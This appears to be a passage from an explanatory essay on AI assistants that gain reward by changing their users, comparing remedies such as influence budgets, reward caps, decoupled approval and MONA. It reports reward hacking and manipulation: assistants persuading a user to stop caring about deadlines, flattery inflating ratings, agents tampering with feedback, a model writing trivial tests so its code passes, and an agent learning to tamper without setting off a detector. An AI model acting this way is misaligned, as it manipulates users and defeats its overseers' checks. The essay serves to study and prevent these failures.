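Choosing the default is hard. The paper suggests three ways to predict how the delicate state would develop. The most principled is to simulate a policy that the designers already trust, which for the assistant could be last year's version. The designers could also write a rule for how attitudes usually change, such as people caring slightly less about deadlines with each year in a job. Or they could assume that the user stays as she is today. This method resembles rewarding a recommender by a model of its user's present interests, and it gets worse the further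 ahead the assistant plans.

All three require a causal model of the user. The score describes a woman who has heard months of remarks but kept the attitudes she would have had without them. Nobody can observe her, and the paper explains that experiments generally can't identify these effects beyond a single step. The company could run a trial to find out how remarks affect attitudes on average, but to calculate the score it would also have to assume how the same user would have reacted with different attitudes. If its model wrongly treats a change of attitude as a passing mood, the assistant still gets credit for persuasion.

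Even a perfect model removes only the incentive to change the delicate state, and the system could still change it by accident. The paper's guarantee of safety therefore also requires the state to be stable, meaning that accidental effects on it are unlikely to be bad. The paper compares a stable state to a puzzle box that opens if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. Political beliefs may be fairly stable in this sense because people encounter pressure from many directions, though an office worker who talks to one assistant all day has less of that protection.

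The researchers tested the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, treating users' interests as delicate and their loyalty to the site as fair game. It slowed the change in interests without much loss of accuracy, and added less than 15 percent to training time. But interests kept drifting, because the simulated users grew fonder of whatever they saw. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and an accurate recommender caused more by showing people the same topics again and again. (Context swapping slowed the drift at first and ended up with more of it.)

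The office assistant could have a similar problem. If a year without clashing deadlines makes its user worse at coping with them, the path-specific score doesn't count this change, because it is calculated as if her dispositions followed the default. The assistant therefore has no incentive either to weaken her ability to cope or to avoid weakening it.

### An influence budget

A limit on total influence would cover accidental changes too. Kanwal and Tran propose comparing the user's expected preferences under the system's policy π with her expected preferences under a baseline policy π₀:

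Δ(t) = d(E[θ_t | π], E[θ_t | π₀])

where θ_t now stands for her preferences at time t and d is some measure of distance. The system may use a policy only if

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every step

B is the influence budget, and δ_max is a cap on each step.

Suppose a questionnaire scores how much the office worker cares about deadlines from 0 to 100, and her score would stay at 70 without the assistant. The company sets the budget B at 200 and δ_max at 5, and measures time in days. An assistant that lowers her score to 66 uses 4 points of the budget a day, so it can keep her score there for 50 days. A small lasting change can therefore use up as much of the budget as a large temporary one, which seems right for this problem.

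Kanwal and Tran intend δ_max to limit the speed of change, but it limits the distance from the baseline at any one time, so the assistant could move her five points overnight. The formula also compares only averages, so if the assistant's policy had an even chance of leaving her at 50 or at 90, the average would still be 70 and the measured influence zero. A designer could fix this second problem by comparing whole distributions.

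More fundamentally, a budget limits the assistant's influence without removing the incentive for it. An assistant that gets more reward when its user cares less will use its budget to make her care less. A path-specific objective gives it no reason to change her attitudes but doesn't limit accidental changes, so the two would work better together than either alone. A penalty on preference shifts also discourages accidental change, and in an earlier simulation it reduced the harm but lowered engagement by 30 percent.

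Kanwal and Tran don't say how large B should be or which baseline to use. They suggest that an educational system might take a human tutor as its baseline, since a tutor is supposed to change people. The equivalent for the office assistant might be a good secretary. They admit that a baseline of no intervention is a poor fit for some people, such as those already addicted. Their framework is a sketch, with no experiments so far.

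It does include another constraint that would be useful here, which is that a system should not increase its user's factual errors. This would stop the assistant from falsely telling the user that a client won't mind a late report, but not from choosing true remarks about easy-going clients because they make her care less.

### Stopping at a target

The company could also keep its simple reward and stop paying for readings below a certain level. In the hourly example, the reward was 10 − m, where m is stress on a scale from 0 to 10. Suppose it becomes

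10 − max(m, 3)

so that lowering stress below 3 earns nothing extra. Unlike a reward for hitting a target exactly, this gives the assistant no reason to raise the stress of someone who is already calm.

Under the cap, fixing the deadline still earns 7H − 8 points over H hours. Persuasion used to earn 9H − 16 because it brought stress down to 1. It now earns 5 points an hour for the first four hours and 7 points an hour after that, which also totals 7H − 8. Persuasion's whole advantage came from the last two points of stress reduction, which the cap no longer rewards.

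The remaining tie gives the assistant no reason to prefer the extension either, so it may settle on whichever option it happens to learn first. The result also depends on setting the cap correctly. With a cap at 2, persuasion earns more than fixing whenever the horizon is longer than four hours. If missing the deadline has no consequences, a cap at 4 makes soothing earn more than either at every horizon. The best cap is the level that good circumstances would produce, which will vary by user and by day.

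The cap does not solve the problem with the strap. Removing the wristband's readings from the reward would, and the assistant could still use them to decide when to interrupt. But the company would then need something else to reward.

### Approval before the effect

One option is to reward the system according to a person's opinion of the action itself. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) begins with a case much like the office assistant. A personal assistant regularly asks its user how satisfied she is, and it may learn to make her easier to satisfy, for example by getting her into the habit of giving high ratings.

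One remedy is to separate the action the system takes from the action the supervisor evaluates. At each step, the system draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, receives the supervisor's feedback on the other, and learns only from that feedback.

Suppose the user honestly rates asking for an extension at 8 and flattery at 4, but flattery puts her in such a good mood that she adds 5 points to whatever she rates next. In ordinary training, she rates flattery right after being flattered, so it scores 9 and beats the extension. With decoupling, the good mood inflates her ratings of both actions equally often, so the extension stays 4 points ahead on average. Uesato and colleagues proved that if tampering adds the same amount to every answer, the system learns on average what it would have learned from honest answers.

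The test used a simulated room where an agent collects apples. The simulation stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average score on the real task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
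| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The approval figures are for the better of two learning algorithms. Most of the improvement came from switching to approval and having the agent optimise only its next action. That agent no longer went looking for the blocks, but it still moved any it came across on its way to the apples. Decoupling prevented most of this remaining movement of the blocks.

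However, the supervisor was a program trained on the true rewards, so it could identify good actions, which a tired office worker can't always do. She would also have to judge actions the assistant never took, which is harder than reacting to what happened. Her pulse can't respond to an action that didn't take place, so decoupled approval requires asking her or someone else.

The assumption about tampering is the more serious weakness. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that it fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which specifically raise approval of themselves. Talking the user out of caring about deadlines is one example, because once she cares less, she thinks better of remarks that play deadlines down and worse of awkward requests for extensions. Decoupling therefore protects against the system improving her mood, but much less reliably against it changing her mind. Uesato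 and colleagues suspect that decoupling may still work if the system seldom tries such actions.

### Approval that looks ahead

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, deal with plans that take several steps. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Instead of adding up present and future rewards, a system trained with MONA chooses the action a that maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

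where r_I is the immediate reward in situation s, and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing how the action turned out.

The office assistant might get 6 points of approval for asking a client for an extension, before the client has answered. This also removes the delayed reward for persuasion. The user's calm in the fifth hour adds nothing to the score of a remark made in the first, so each remark has to win approval by itself. An overseer who sees where the remarks are leading can reject them. Even an overseer who doesn't see it won't reward the remarks for succeeding.

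Farquhar and colleagues proved that a system trained this way has an incentive to control its present situation, reward and approval, but not any later ones. So the assistant has no incentive to make its user judge it more leniently in the future.

In one experiment with MONA, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write valid but trivial tests, all with the same correct output, so that nearly any code would pass. It earned high measured reward, but its code did badly on proper tests that the researchers had withheld. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward and wrote better code. MONA still worked when the overseer's estimates were fairly noisy. But when the overseer's approval depended on actual outcomes, the model could again learn multi-step tricks.

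MONA can't prevent misbehaviour that is rewarded within a single step, and Farquhar and colleagues give flattery as an example. If the assistant's immediate reward includes the wristband's reading, it can still increase that reward by loosening the strap. It can also do so by making a bad action sound good to the overseer. The company could accidentally restore the longer-term incentive if it keeps whichever version retains the most customers, since selection had this effect in Krueger and colleagues' small game.

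The method also needs an overseer. If the user approves each action, her standards may still drift over the years, even though the assistant has no incentive to change them. A panel of outsiders would have steadier standards but wouldn't know that this client always says yes. The method also limits performance, because the system can't learn good strategies that its overseer doesn't recognise. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of the time, whose risks they considered limited. The loss in performance might be small for an assistant whose useful actions are mostly ordinary, such as rescheduling a meeting.

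### Long-term well-being as the objective

Some researchers would rather measure the effect on users over a longer period. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that companies should offer at least one chatbot mode trained for users' long-term well-being instead of their approval of the next reply. Users would opt in and choose whether the chatbot acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. The chatbot would briefly explain any disagreement, and the user could overrule it.

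They use the example of someone who keeps asking whether a romantic interest is really just busy. Reassuring the person once is reasonable, but doing so for weeks may keep them from facing the truth. Rating each reply on its own would not reveal this.

Anderson and colleagues suggest several training signals. The cheapest is to score each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping the user to tolerate uncertainty. A company could also train a model to predict the outcome from part of a conversation. The most expensive is to follow up with people after days or weeks and prefer the conversations that led to less regret or more clarity. The researchers would first use these follow-ups to evaluate the chatbot, and train on them only after validating them.

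This would help with soothing, because a user whose assistant played music until the deadline passed would say so in the follow-up. But much of the incentive to change her would then come from the slower reading. Someone who has stopped caring about deadlines doesn't regret missing them, and may report being more satisfied with her life than before. A follow-up on regret is a form of final reward and has the same weakness.

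Infrequent measurement gives some protection, because an assistant scored by one questionnaire every six weeks would have trouble learning which remarks had raised the scores. But a model that predicts the outcome from each conversation is meant to remove this difficulty, and it would make persuasion easier to learn along with every other way of raising the scores.

Anderson and colleagues mention some outcomes that are harder to improve by changing what the user wants, such as more accurate beliefs and progress towards her goals. If she writes down in January that she wants to deliver her work on time and no longer cares about this in June, her record of doing so won't improve as a result. But fixing her goals in January brings back the risk of lock-in, so she would need a way to revise them, perhaps after a few weeks without the assistant. Anderson and colleagues also want explicit limits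 on manipulation and unjustified agreement, which suggests that they don't expect the well-being score alone to prevent them.

They also discuss objections about privacy and paternalism. Follow-ups could turn into surveillance, and a coach that challenges users could promote its maker's values. They propose keeping data collection minimal and voluntary, and letting users leave the mode. They are probably right that the current alternative, training on approval and engagement, also shapes people's lives and gets less scrutiny.

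### Checking what the assistant has learned

Every remedy leaves the assistant some way to gain reward by changing the user, so the company still has to find out what it does. Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of user tampering suggests a test in which the company trains a second assistant in an environment where its actions can't alter the user, then compares how the two behave.

Uesato and colleagues effectively ran such a comparison. The agent whose rewards were out of reach still disturbed the blocks in 6 percent of episodes, presumably by bumping into them. The agent trained with decoupled approval did so at the same rate, which is therefore not evidence that it tampered on purpose. The 78 percent rate under ordinary training is far above this background rate, so that agent clearly learned to tamper.

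The office company could build simulated users from its records and train ten assistants on users whose dispositions can change and ten on users whose dispositions are frozen. It would then give all twenty the same conversations. Suppose the assistants trained on changeable users played down a deadline in 9 percent of their messages and the others did so in 2 percent, with little overlap between the groups. This would be good evidence that the first group had learned to play down deadlines because doing so changes people. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence that the assistants had not learned this, because simulated users can change only in ways that the company thought to include.

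The company should also track outcomes that don't affect the assistant's reward, as Farquhar and colleagues did with their held-out tests, because the meaning of a falling stress score depends on what else changes.

| What accompanies the lower score | What the assistant has probably changed |
|---|---|
| Fewer clashing deadlines, and work still on time | The situation |
| The score rises again within hours, and the deadlines are still there | The momentary state |
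| The score stays low for weeks without the assistant, and more work is late | Lasting dispositions |
| The user's own evening reports are as tense as before | The reading alone |

These patterns are only clues. Work can be late because a supplier failed, and a user may care less about deadlines because she has had a child. Comparing users who have the assistant with a randomly chosen group still waiting for it would account for most such coincidences.

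If these measures are added to the reward, so that the assistant loses points when work is late or attitudes shift, it may learn to change users in ways the measures don't detect. Something similar happened with the tampering detector in Uesato and colleagues' experiment. The detector caught every episode with tampering when they tested it on an ordinary agent that it had not encountered in training. They then trained a new agent with a penalty whenever the detector fired. This agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time, going back and forth between them, and in 46 percent of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector. Uesato and colleagues point out that a developer can instead use a detector to decide whether to release a system. The office company could use its records of late work and its questionnaires this way, provided that it doesn't keep adjusting the assistant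 until it passes.
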